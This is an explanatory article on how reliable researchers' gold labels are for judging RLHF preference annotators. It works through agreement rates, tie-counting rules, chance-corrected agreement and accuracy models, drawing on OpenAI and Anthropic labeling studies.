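# How reliable are researchers' gold labels as the standard for preference annotators?

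## What a gold label is and how it is used to judge annotators

A gold label is the answer that a research team treats as correct when it trains, tests or monitors annotators. Annotators, also called labelers, are people the team pays to judge the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The team's researchers design the task and set the standard, and in many projects the gold label for a comparison is the response that a researcher chose.

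One such comparison comes from a project in which OpenAI hired labelers to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair drawn at random from the data. In the original post, a dog owner writes that fleas in the area no longer respond to the usual treatments and that only a drug called Comfortis works. The owner has read of severe reactions to it and asks what other people use. According to Summary A, the fleas are developing resistance to most products, "including Comfortis", and the owner wants something lasting that won't harm the dogs. According to Summary B, nothing is working, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the owner wants information on the drug.

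The paper doesn't report anyone's verdict on this pair, so the choices here are invented. Suppose a researcher picks B because A gets the central fact about Comfortis wrong, and a labeler picks A because B never mentions harm to the dogs. If the pair belongs to a gold set (a collection of comparisons with gold labels), the labeler's choice counts as an error. The labeler might object that B is wrong too, since Comfortis did work.

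### Why teams want labelers to choose as researchers would

The choice matters because a second model learns from it. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty for a single comparison:

penalty = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

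The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this link between scores and choices to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If summary B scores one point above A, the predicted chance that a person prefers B is 73%. The penalty is 0.31 if the label is B and 1.31 if it is A. Training on the researcher's choice, B, widens the gap, while training on the labeler's choice, A, narrows it. The team then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

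One labeler's habits can affect many comparisons in this process. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at once for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions. A ranking of nine yields up to 36 comparisons.

In 2019, an OpenAI summarization project produced a model whose summaries the labelers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. For a later project, Stiennon and colleagues therefore defined the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because the team could not do all the comparisons itself. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this arrangement extension, meaning that labelers extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. Under extension, a designer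 who thinks a labeler got a comparison wrong has no reason not to overrule the labeler. Coyne also describes roles in which labelers' disagreement with the designers carries weight, but testing labelers against researchers' answers fits extension best.

### Teaching, selecting and checking

Teams use gold labels in three ways, one of which is teaching. New labelers on the Reddit project went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), a project on fitting answers about vaccines to a reader's existing views, did the same on a smaller scale. Crowd workers judged nine examples and then saw the correct choice, the reasons for it, and highlighted passages with further explanation.

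Gold labels are also used to decide which annotators to hire and keep. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests for candidates who wanted to annotate for Meta's models. One had 31 questions, in which candidates graded responses or ranked several responses to the same prompt. Team members had answered the questions beforehand, and candidates had to match the team on at least 27 (87%) to pass. Ouyang and colleagues looked for about 75% agreement with researchers, both on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text, but made the final selection by their own judgment. The Russian-language evaluation project in *Eye of Judgement* (2025) set the pass mark at 0.7. When a candidate's score differed from the reference answer, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. These thresholds are hard to compare because the questions differ, and 87% would be easier to reach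 on a test with many easy pairs.

Little is publicly known about current practice. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, could not determine whether Meta tested the people who made preference comparisons or only those who wrote example responses, and it found nothing about this in Meta's later publications.

Teams also use gold labels to estimate the quality of a finished dataset. Most comparisons in the Reddit data came from a single labeler, so they couldn't be checked against another labeler's choice. The researchers occasionally did the task themselves, measured how often each labeler agreed with them, and averaged the results, giving more weight to labelers who had done more comparisons. They estimated 73% agreement for the reward model's data. Labelers also marked their confidence in each comparison on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the team found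 the confidence level above which it expected 80% agreement with researchers, and it used only labels above that level when choosing among candidate reward models.

A mistaken gold label can teach labelers the mistake when it is used for training, cause a good labeler to lose the job when it is used for screening, and distort the estimate of a dataset's quality when it is used to measure that quality.

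### Gold labels, facts and votes

Some labeling tasks come close to having the known truth that the word "gold" suggests. But according to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, the best golden data a team can get often comes from experts, who make mistakes and face ambiguous items like everyone else. Its example of an ambiguous item is whether a photograph of a Lego figure with a Lego guitar contains a guitar.

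Anyone can reread the post in the flea comparison and confirm that Comfortis worked for this owner. But deciding which summary is better requires weighing a false detail against a missing one. The instructions to labelers listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions." A researcher's gold label on such a pair therefore records one person's judgment about how to weigh those qualities.

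A gold label in this sense also differs from a majority vote of labelers. Stiennon and colleagues show a second pair of summaries, which they selected for its difficulty, of a post by a bride anxious about shopping for a dress. Summary A misstates something she wrote, while Summary B is accurate but misses the gist. Four labelers chose A and three chose B, so a majority vote would favor A, but a researcher who cares most about accuracy would choose B, and neither choice would be proof that the other is wrong.

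Papers use the term differently, though. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when a user's stored preferences suit the task at hand, uses "gold label" for the unanimous answer of three annotators who saw no labels from the authors. The result is a consensus gold set, meaning one built by voting. The dataset excludes cases on which the three disagreed, so a labeler would probably find it easier than a random sample.

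### Agreement rates, ties and chance

The usual score for a labeler is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. The definition is simple until someone answers "about the same". Take an invented case of 100 comparisons. The labeler and the researcher both name a winner on 70 of them, and it is the same winner on 56. On 5 pairs both call a tie, and on the remaining 25 only one of them does. At least three ways of counting are in use:

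| Rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as a third answer | (56 + 5) / 100 | 61% |
| Give half a point when only one person calls a tie | (56 + 5 + 12.5) / 100 | 73.5% |
| Drop every pair on which either person calls a tie | 56 / 70 | 80% |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the half-point rule to crowd workers and to themselves in *LIMA*. Stiennon and colleagues dropped the ties. The choice of rule changes real results about as much as it changes these. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared human votes on chatbot answers with the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On one set of 1,343 votes, the two agreed 66% of the time with ties counted, and 85% of the time on the 859 votes left after ties were removed. For pairs of human judges on the same benchmark, *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) cites agreement of 65% with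 ties and 81.5% without.

Excluding ties removes mostly close calls, so the higher agreement figure describes an easier set of comparisons. It also raises agreement by chance, since two people who answer at random match a third of the time with three options and half of the time with two.

Chance-corrected agreement allows for the guessing. It is the agreement above what guessing would give, as a share of the most that was possible above guessing:

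chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the two-way case in the table's last row, observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.50, so the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A labeler who matches the researcher on 80% of pairs is therefore 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative score means two people disagree more often than they would by guessing.

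Chance agreement is 50% if each person picks either option half the time, which is a fair assumption when the software shuffles which response appears on the left. Cohen's kappa, the most common version of the formula, instead calculates chance agreement from how often each person actually gave each answer. Unofficial Google Data Science illustrates why with two people who never look at the pictures but each roll a die and say "guitar" only on a six. They agree 72% of the time. Chance agreement also exceeds 50% in comparisons when the options are "new model" and "old model" and both judges favor the new one on 80% of pairs. It is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of only 0.375.

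Published figures can look far apart for this reason. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a raw agreement of 0.827 and a Krippendorff's alpha (a close relative of kappa) of 0.478 for human judges on MT-Bench, the chatbot benchmark above. With chance agreement at 50%, the formula would turn 0.827 into 0.65, so lopsided votes or a different treatment of ties probably explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.478. *ReFigBench* (2026) compared an automated judge with human annotators on redrawn scientific figures, and about 30% of the human judgments named no winner. Three-way agreement of 52.6% corresponded to a kappa of 0.28. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without the number of options and the rule for ties.

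### Reliability and validity

Even a perfect agreement rate doesn't show that the judgments are right. Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree. Validity is the extent to which a judgment captures what it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads five pounds too high is reliable, but it is less valid than an accurate one.

Researchers can agree on a label and still be wrong. Suppose three of them must pick the more truthful of two answers about when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. One answer is plain and gives the right year, 1928, while the other is confident and well written but gives 1938. If nobody looks up the date, all three may choose the polished answer, and if they do this on every such pair, they will agree perfectly and be wrong every time. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which people judging language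 models favored assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to judge without outside help. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*. For example, almost any group would be unanimous if told always to choose the longer response.

However, low reliability does limit validity. If a person answers the same question differently on different days, at least some of those answers fail to capture what the question was meant to measure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and participants chose the answer they personally would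 rather receive, so the results may not apply to researchers who use written criteria. But a researcher's gold label is often a single judgment, and being a researcher doesn't guarantee that they would make the same judgment again or that a colleague would agree.

A labeler's score against gold labels therefore measures agreement between two fallible judges, but the team treats it as a measure of the labeler alone. That is safe when any other researcher would have given the same gold labels. On the Reddit summaries, researchers who judged the same pairs agreed only about 73% of the time. If a labeler there matches the gold labels on 75% of comparisons, the score doesn't show how much of the other 25% is the labeler's error.

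## How often researchers agree with each other

In two early projects, in 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers measured how often they agreed with each other, and later papers still cite the results.

### The 2019 and 2020 measurements

The earlier project, whose labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor, was described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on several kinds of human choices and checked data quality for two of them. In the sentiment task, people read a short excerpt from a book and chose the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. In the summary task, they chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers had sent written instructions and about 100 example comparisons to Scale AI, the data-labeling company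 through which the labelers worked.

Five different labelers had answered 5% of the queries. The team sampled 100 of these, all with responses from the model before it was trained on human choices, and two authors labeled each one. (The paper doesn't make clear whether there were 100 queries per task or in total, but the margins of error fit 100 per task.) The two authors picked the same response 62% of the time on sentiment and 61% on summaries, each ±5 points, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed about as often on both tasks, although sentiment looks like the simpler question. The authors had designed both tasks, yet they disagreed about the best response on nearly four queries in ten.

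Pairs that included a labeler agreed less often than pairs of authors. An author and a labeler chose the same response 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries, while two labelers did so 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers' data contained a good deal of signal but was lower in quality than the authors' data.

These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, and the main text has different ones. In the main text, authors agree with labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, but in the table those are the rates of agreement between two labelers, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's figures in their survey.

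The mix-up matters most for summaries. According to the main text, authors and labelers agreed more often on summaries than on the other task. According to the table, they agreed less often on summaries, and labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors. A standard that labelers shared but the authors didn't would explain the table's result, and there is some evidence of one. Given a choice between a human-written summary and the first three sentences of the post, copied word for word, most labelers preferred the copied sentences on 97% of posts. The authors suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Still, given the margins of error, the gap between 46% and 38% could be chance.

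For the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues used pairs of summaries instead of sets of four. Their main figures cover only pairs in which both summaries came from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written summaries, because researchers had labeled more of these pairs than any other kind. Excluding ties, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points).

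Each margin is one standard error, so a 95% interval is about twice as wide. The researchers' true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 81%. Roughly 120 independent pairs would produce an error of that size, which is a small sample for a figure that later work has relied on.

Labelers matched researchers 4 points more often than researchers matched each other, but this gap is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so the two rates may be equal. A real gap is also possible, since the team had kept the labelers who agreed with it most. The paper's introduction describes the labelers' rate as "nearly as high" as the researchers', although the measured rate is higher. Other pairings in the project had similar agreement rates. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, and on the final evaluations they agreed both with researchers and with each other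 73% of the time.

### Three projects that report only the labelers' agreement

Later projects often published agreement rates for labelers without publishing how often researchers agreed with each other. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two people was neutral. The appendix that lists these rates doesn't include one for agreement between researchers.

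Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT against researchers' labels, but they report agreement among labelers instead. Those who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed more often, at 77.3%. (The margins on both figures, about 1.5 points, are 95% intervals, so they are not comparable with the margins above.) For agreement among researchers, the paper cites the 73% from the Reddit summaries, although InstructGPT's prompts included brainstorming, fiction, chat and factual questions. That figure doesn't show whether researchers would agree more or less often on such a mixture.

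The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons from the test set. The crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest response or, when their job was to provoke bad behavior, the more harmful one. The team mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing and conversation without checking whether they agreed with the researchers.

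The dataset already left out comparisons on which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement. But the team suspected that an unlucky draw of these 320 comparisons had lowered it, because its preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) predicted the crowdworkers' choices several points less accurately on them than on the full test set. In discussing the result, Bai and colleagues don't say how often two Anthropic researchers agreed with each other. The 63% could therefore mean that the crowdworkers misjudged what the researchers wanted, or that the researchers were nearly as divided among themselves.

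The time required may explain some of these gaps. Measuring how often researchers agree with each other takes two researchers' answers per item, rather than the one needed to compare labelers with researchers. WebGPT comparisons took about ten minutes each, so a second researcher would have needed about 17 hours for 100 of them. The resulting agreement rate would have had a standard error of four or five percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 73% from 60%, but not from 77%. To distinguish 73% from 77% with 95% confidence, a team would need more than 900 pairs for each rate.

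### The figures on one scale

The raw percentages from 2019 and 2020 can't be compared directly, because people chose among four options in 2019 and between two in 2020. The table so adds chance-corrected agreement in parentheses, using 25% as the chance rate for the 2019 tasks and 50% for the rest. A dash means the paper's account of its data quality doesn't give that agreement rate.

| Project | Choice | Two researchers | Researcher and labeler | Two labelers |
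|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Best of four | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) | 38% (0.17) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Best of four | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) | 46% (0.28) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Better of two, ties dropped | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) | 72% (0.44), on the training data |
| Nakano and colleagues, answers with references | Better of two, half a point for one-sided ties | — | 74% (0.48) | 73% (0.46) |
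| Ouyang and colleagues, mixed prompts | Ranking of several | — | — | 73% (0.45) for training labelers, 77% (0.55) for the separate group |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | Better of two, weakest preferences dropped | — | 63% (0.26) | — |

Researchers' agreement with each other on summaries barely changed between 2019 and 2020, going from 0.48 to 0.46, with a standard error of about 0.07 or 0.08 on each figure. Over the same period, labelers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, far more than sampling error could explain.

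In 2019, Scale AI trained and tested freelancers mainly on questions that several of its trusted labelers had answered alike, and only sometimes checked them against the researchers' labels. It also had to deliver data quickly, because the model was learning while the labels came in. In 2020, the researchers used their own choices to train the labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls, and fired the lowest performers. These changes plausibly closed most of the gap, but the figures aren't enough to prove it, because the summaries came from a different model and the 2020 team dropped ties.

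Correcting for chance also doesn't make agreement on a four-way choice fully comparable with agreement on a two-way choice. Two researchers might rank four summaries in the same order except that their top two are swapped. They would disagree about which of the four is best but agree on five of the six possible pairs. In this case, the four-way question understates how similar their judgments are.

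The formula can also overstate agreement. Suppose two of the four summaries are plainly bad and neither researcher can tell the other two apart. If each picks one of those two at random, they will agree half the time. Because the formula assumes chance agreement of 25%, it gives them a score of 0.33, even though they were guessing on the only hard part of the question. Nobody knows how often either situation arose in 2019, so the closeness of 0.48 and 0.46 is partly luck.

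The WebGPT figures need a smaller adjustment. When items on which only one person marks a tie earn half a point, two people who answer at random score slightly above 50%. If each marks a tie on a fifth of the items, chance agreement is 52%, and the 74% agreement between researchers and labelers becomes 0.46 after correcting for chance, instead of 0.48.

### Close pairs lower agreement

Agreement depends heavily on which responses people have to compare. In the Reddit project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons. These set a human-written summary against one that a model had produced at high temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. When both summaries were high-temperature samples from a single model that had been through reinforcement learning, researchers agreed only about 65% of the time. (They reached about 95% where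 they had discussed the comparisons with each other.)

On the chance-corrected scale, 65% agreement is 0.30 and 80% is 0.60, so agreement varied much more between kinds of pair than from one project to the next. Labelers showed the same pattern, with agreement rates ranging from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

A team that picks its gold set from easy pairs will therefore see high agreement and may expect the same on the rest of its data. But many of the pairs a reward model learns from are close. Ziegler and colleagues point out that its training data consists largely of responses that one model wrote to the same prompt, which tend to be similar.

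*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of the same effect. It covers deep-research systems, which search the scientific literature and write a long report with citations. The team hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, through a freelancing platform to act as judges. Because the judges were not the paper's authors, the study doesn't measure how often researchers agree with each other, but it shows how agreement changes when the judges and instructions stay the same and the systems vary.

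For each of 200 computer-science questions, two experts each read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. The team then split the rankings into 600 pairs.

Over all six systems, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The rate was much higher for systems that were far apart in quality:

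| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts |
|---|---|
| The highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked | 73.1% |
| One high, one middling, one low | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| The top three | 57.0% |
| The top two | 55.3% |

If the experts had used "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" equally often, chance agreement would be one third. The chance-corrected scores would then be about 0.60 for the most distant pair of systems and 0.33 for the top two, close to the top and bottom of the range for researchers on Reddit summaries.

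The two-system figures are rough. Six systems make 15 possible pairings, so if each came up equally often, each figure rests on only about 40 pairs of reports, and the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points. The gap alone would be suggestive at best, but it is more convincing because the Reddit researchers showed the same pattern when judging a different kind of text.

The study's agreement rate also depends heavily on how ties are counted. In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement when one expert calls a tie and the other names a winner. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half a point for such cases would raise the rate to 82.9%, but that can't be right as described. Only 45% of pairs are disagreements, so half a point for every one of them would raise the rate to just 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9% if about 28% of pairs had a tie on one side only. Whatever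 the exact rule was, in a large share of the disagreements behind the 55.0% figure, one expert saw a difference and the other saw none, which is milder than two experts preferring opposite reports.

Hwang and colleagues also list agreement rates from other benchmarks for research reports, including 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA. They attribute their own lower figure partly to the rule for ties and partly to having compared six systems, several of them close in quality, while those projects compared three or four.

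The effect of close pairs may also limit how far the older figures apply today. Bai and colleagues expected that the best response would become harder to identify as models improved. When they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, their preference model became less accurate as the threshold rose. They note that several causes contribute to this result, including a shortage of very good responses to learn from and the tendency of two high-scoring responses to have similar scores. The result also concerns a model's predictions, which are only indirect evidence about people. But if the same holds for human judges, researchers who compare two competent answers from a current model may well agree less often than researchers did on GPT-2's summaries.

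### Measurements from 2026

The projects from 2019 to 2022 all used models that are now several generations old, so their agreement rates are best treated as historical. More recent measurements come from tasks that differ in important ways from choosing the better response.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests automated scoring methods on political science studies, includes the data closest in form to preference annotation. People picked one of two short statements and could not answer "equal". On the 140 pairs that several people judged, two judgments of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, or 0.50 after correction for chance. The raters were not researchers and the statements were not model responses, but the corrected figure is close to the 0.46 for researchers in 2020.

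Agreement can be much higher when the judges follow detailed criteria. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs under a protocol with four criteria. They could pick either side as better or choose one of two kinds of tie. All three gave the same label on 70 pairs and gave three different labels on only 5, so any two of them agreed about 78% of the time on average. The paper reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.71 among all three.

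The raw agreement rate of 78% is almost the same as the 77% between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries. Corrected for chance, however, the 77% becomes only 0.54, because those judges had two options instead of four. The paper concludes that under this protocol the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". That seems too strong when the three people judging were not unanimous 30% of the time, though their agreement is high compared with the earlier projects.

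*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether a language model's advice loses sight of what the person is trying to achieve. Two authors scored the same 191 items on three dimensions, and their weighted kappa, a form of chance-corrected agreement for scores on a scale, was between 0.82 and 0.91. Two outside raters, guided only by worked examples and a comprehension check, agreed almost as closely with the average of the authors' scores, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.90.

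These figures are much higher than 0.46, but they measure agreement on a different task. The authors scored pieces of advice on a rubric rather than choosing between two responses. One dimension is whether the advice names a specific constraint the person mentioned and takes it into account, which a rater can check by rereading. Agreement among the authors and among the outside raters was lowest on the dimension that required more mental work.

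The paper's quadratic weighting also matters. It penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement, so small disagreements lower the score only slightly. A choice between two responses doesn't allow for small disagreements. Two researchers who find a pair almost even but lean in opposite directions could give both responses nearly identical scores on a rubric and still count as disagreeing completely about which is better.

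## What an agreement rate says about accuracy

On the Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same summary 73% of the time, and a labeler and a researcher did so 77% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, which is the share of comparisons on which a person picks the response that is actually better. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about why people disagree. Two simple assumptions fit the 73% equally well but imply quite different things about the gold labels.

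### If every comparison has a right answer

Suppose every comparison has one right answer. A researcher finds it with probability r and a labeler with probability a, and a mistake by one of them makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Under this independent-error model, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a more convenient form:

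2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2r − 1)

The left side is chance-corrected agreement for a two-way choice. Each factor on the right is one person's accuracy on the same scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

For two researchers the factors are equal, so 0.46 = (2r − 1)², which makes 2r − 1 about 0.68 and r about 0.84. For a labeler and a researcher, 0.54 = (2a − 1) × 0.68, which makes a about 0.90. Two researchers can therefore disagree on 27% of comparisons while each is wrong on only 16%, because they are rarely both wrong on the same comparison.

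The formula also limits how high a labeler can score. A labeler who is always right has a = 1, so agreement equals r, which is only 84% for a single researcher. The researcher's errors on the other 16% of comparisons would be counted as the labeler's.

The accuracy estimates, 90% for labelers and 84% for researchers, are too uncertain to show which group judged better. The 95% interval for agreement between researchers, 65% to 81%, puts researcher accuracy, r, anywhere from 77% to 89%. The less accurate the researchers are, the more accurate labelers must be to match them 77% of the time. Holding that 77% fixed, labeler accuracy, a, would be 99% at the bottom of the researchers' interval and 84% at the top, where the researchers are more accurate. A true agreement rate of 76%, both between two researchers and between a labeler and a researcher, is within one standard error of both measurements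 and would make both groups 86% accurate. James recommends publishing agreement rates with confidence intervals, and here the interval is wide enough that the two groups may not differ in accuracy.

### If some comparisons have no right answer

Now suppose that some comparisons are clear to everyone and that on the rest each person in effect flips a coin. If c is the share of clear comparisons, two people agree on all of those and on half of the others:

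agreement = c + (1 − c)/2

An agreement rate of 73% then means that 46% of comparisons are clear and 54% are coin flips. Nobody has made a mistake, because the two responses in each coin-flip comparison are equally good as far as anyone can tell.

The highest score a labeler can expect is lower in this coin-flip model, at 73%, because nothing a labeler knows about the responses helps predict how the researcher's coin lands. The 77% that labelers actually scored would have to be partly luck, which is possible given the margins of error.

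| | Independent errors | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 27% disagreement | Mistakes | Comparisons with no better response |
| A researcher's accuracy | 84% | 100% on the clear 46%, undefined on the rest |
| Expected score of the best possible labeler | 84% | 73% |
| Effect of taking a majority vote | Higher agreement with researchers | None |

### Testing the two models with votes

Stiennon and colleagues report a result that is relevant to the last row. On the training comparisons that several labelers answered, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training data.

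Under the independent-error model, rates of 72% for both kinds of pair make everyone about 83% accurate. A vote of three labelers is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) ≈ 0.92

A judge who is 92% accurate should agree with an 83% accurate researcher about 78% of the time. Under the coin-flip model, agreement should stay at 72%, because the majority of three coin flips is also a coin flip. The measured agreement is 77%, which is close to the first prediction and well above the second.

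The paper's appendix has data for a similar test on four more sets of comparisons, with labelers only. It lists how often two labelers agreed, and how often a labeler agreed with the vote of at least three others. The last column below gives the independent-error prediction for a vote of exactly three. The coin-flip prediction is the same as the second column.

| Summaries compared | Two labelers | Labeler and vote, measured | Labeler and vote, predicted |
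|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries | 68.6% | 74.4% (±2.0) | 74.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained the same way | 70.8% | 73.1% (±2.9) | 76.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences | 60.4% | 66.0% (±7.6) | 64.5% |
| News articles, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written summaries | 66.9% | 74.5% (±6.8) | 72.5% |

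Voting raised agreement in all four sets, though only the first gain is larger than about two standard errors. Together with the vote against researchers, these gains make it hard to believe that people either all see the answer or all guess.

The measured agreement rates are consistent with a fair number of pairs having no better response. Suppose a fifth of comparisons are coin flips, and on the others each person picks the better response 87% of the time. Two people then agree 72% of the time, and a vote of three agrees with a researcher 77% of the time, exactly as measured. The best possible labeler would score about 80% in this case, compared with 83% if no comparison were a coin flip.

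Voting also cannot show that the winning answer is right, because it recovers whatever answer the judges lean toward, for good reasons or bad. The independent-error model gives the same numbers if "the right answer" is replaced throughout with "the answer most people prefer".

The independent-error model also fits the Reddit figures poorly. If labelers were 90% accurate, they would agree with each other about 82% of the time. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which also supplied the 73% and 77%, they agreed only 68.6% of the time (±1.7), which suggests an accuracy of about 80%. But a labeler at 80% and a researcher at 84% should agree about 71% of the time, and the appendix reports 77.7% (±2.1). No pair of accuracies fits all three rates, even if some comparisons are harder than others, as long as both groups judged the same comparisons. The gap is between two and three standard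 errors, so chance could explain part of it. The labelers who shared comparisons with researchers may also have been better than average. Either way, the 90% is best treated as an illustration of the formula.

A team that wants to know which model is nearer the truth for its own task needs four judgments per comparison. Three researchers aren't enough. If any two agree 73% of the time, all three will be unanimous on 59.5% of comparisons under either model. With four researchers, the models differ in how often the group splits two against two, which is 11% of the time under independent errors and 20% under coin flips. A couple of hundred comparisons would be enough to tell those apart. (The labelers' votes could discriminate between the models for the same reason, since three labelers and a researcher make four judges.)

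### Shared mistakes

Both models assume that the judges' errors are independent. People who learned the task from the same instructions, or who like the same style of writing, may well make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement rate overstates their accuracy.

In a hypothetical set of comparisons, a fifth pair a long, padded response with a short, better one, and every researcher wrongly prefers the padded one. Any two researchers agree on all of these pairs. For their overall agreement to be 73%, they must agree on about 66% of the rest, which by the independent-error formula means each is right on about 78% of those. Each researcher is then right on only 63% of all comparisons, but applying the formula to the overall agreement rate gives 84%. A labeler who correctly preferred the short responses would be marked wrong on all the padded pairs.

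Labelers and researchers might share a preference for longer summaries, and the Reddit project measured it. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, always choosing the longer one would have matched labelers' choices 54.4% of the time (±1.3) and researchers' choices 55.5% (±4.3). If a labeler and a researcher had this preference and otherwise chose at random, they would agree only 50.5% of the time, so it accounts for hardly any of their 77% agreement. The preference was stronger for news articles, where choosing the longer summary matched labelers' choices 62.4% of the time, but two labelers who shared only that preference would still agree just about 53% of the time.

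Voting can strengthen labelers' shared tastes as well as their shared insights. On summaries from the model trained on human preferences, the rule of picking the longer summary matched single labelers 56% of the time and the vote of several labelers 80% of the time. But the 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and in two of the other three sets the vote favored longer summaries slightly less than single labelers did.

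Whether favoring length is a mistake depends on the task. A longer summary usually covers more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues call the balance between length and coverage an arbitrary choice. In their study, adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 points, to about 65%. An agreement rate can't show whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is the better measure of quality, because the researchers favored length about as much as the labelers did.

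### Spearman's correction

Statisticians have worked on imperfect standards for more than a century. In 1904, according to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for errors of measurement. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. Spearman divided it out:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

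When judges choose each of two options half the time, their chance-corrected agreement equals the correlation between their answers. Spearman's formula also gives the ceiling on a perfect labeler's agreement with the researchers. The researchers' reliability is 0.46, so even a perfect labeler's answers can correlate with theirs at no more than √0.46, or 0.68, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 84%.

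Unofficial Google Data Science describes a modern version for two groups of raters, such as experts and laypeople. This version divides the chance-corrected agreement between the groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each group. A result near 1 means the groups would agree almost perfectly if each could average away its members' inconsistency. A lower result means the groups judge by different standards.

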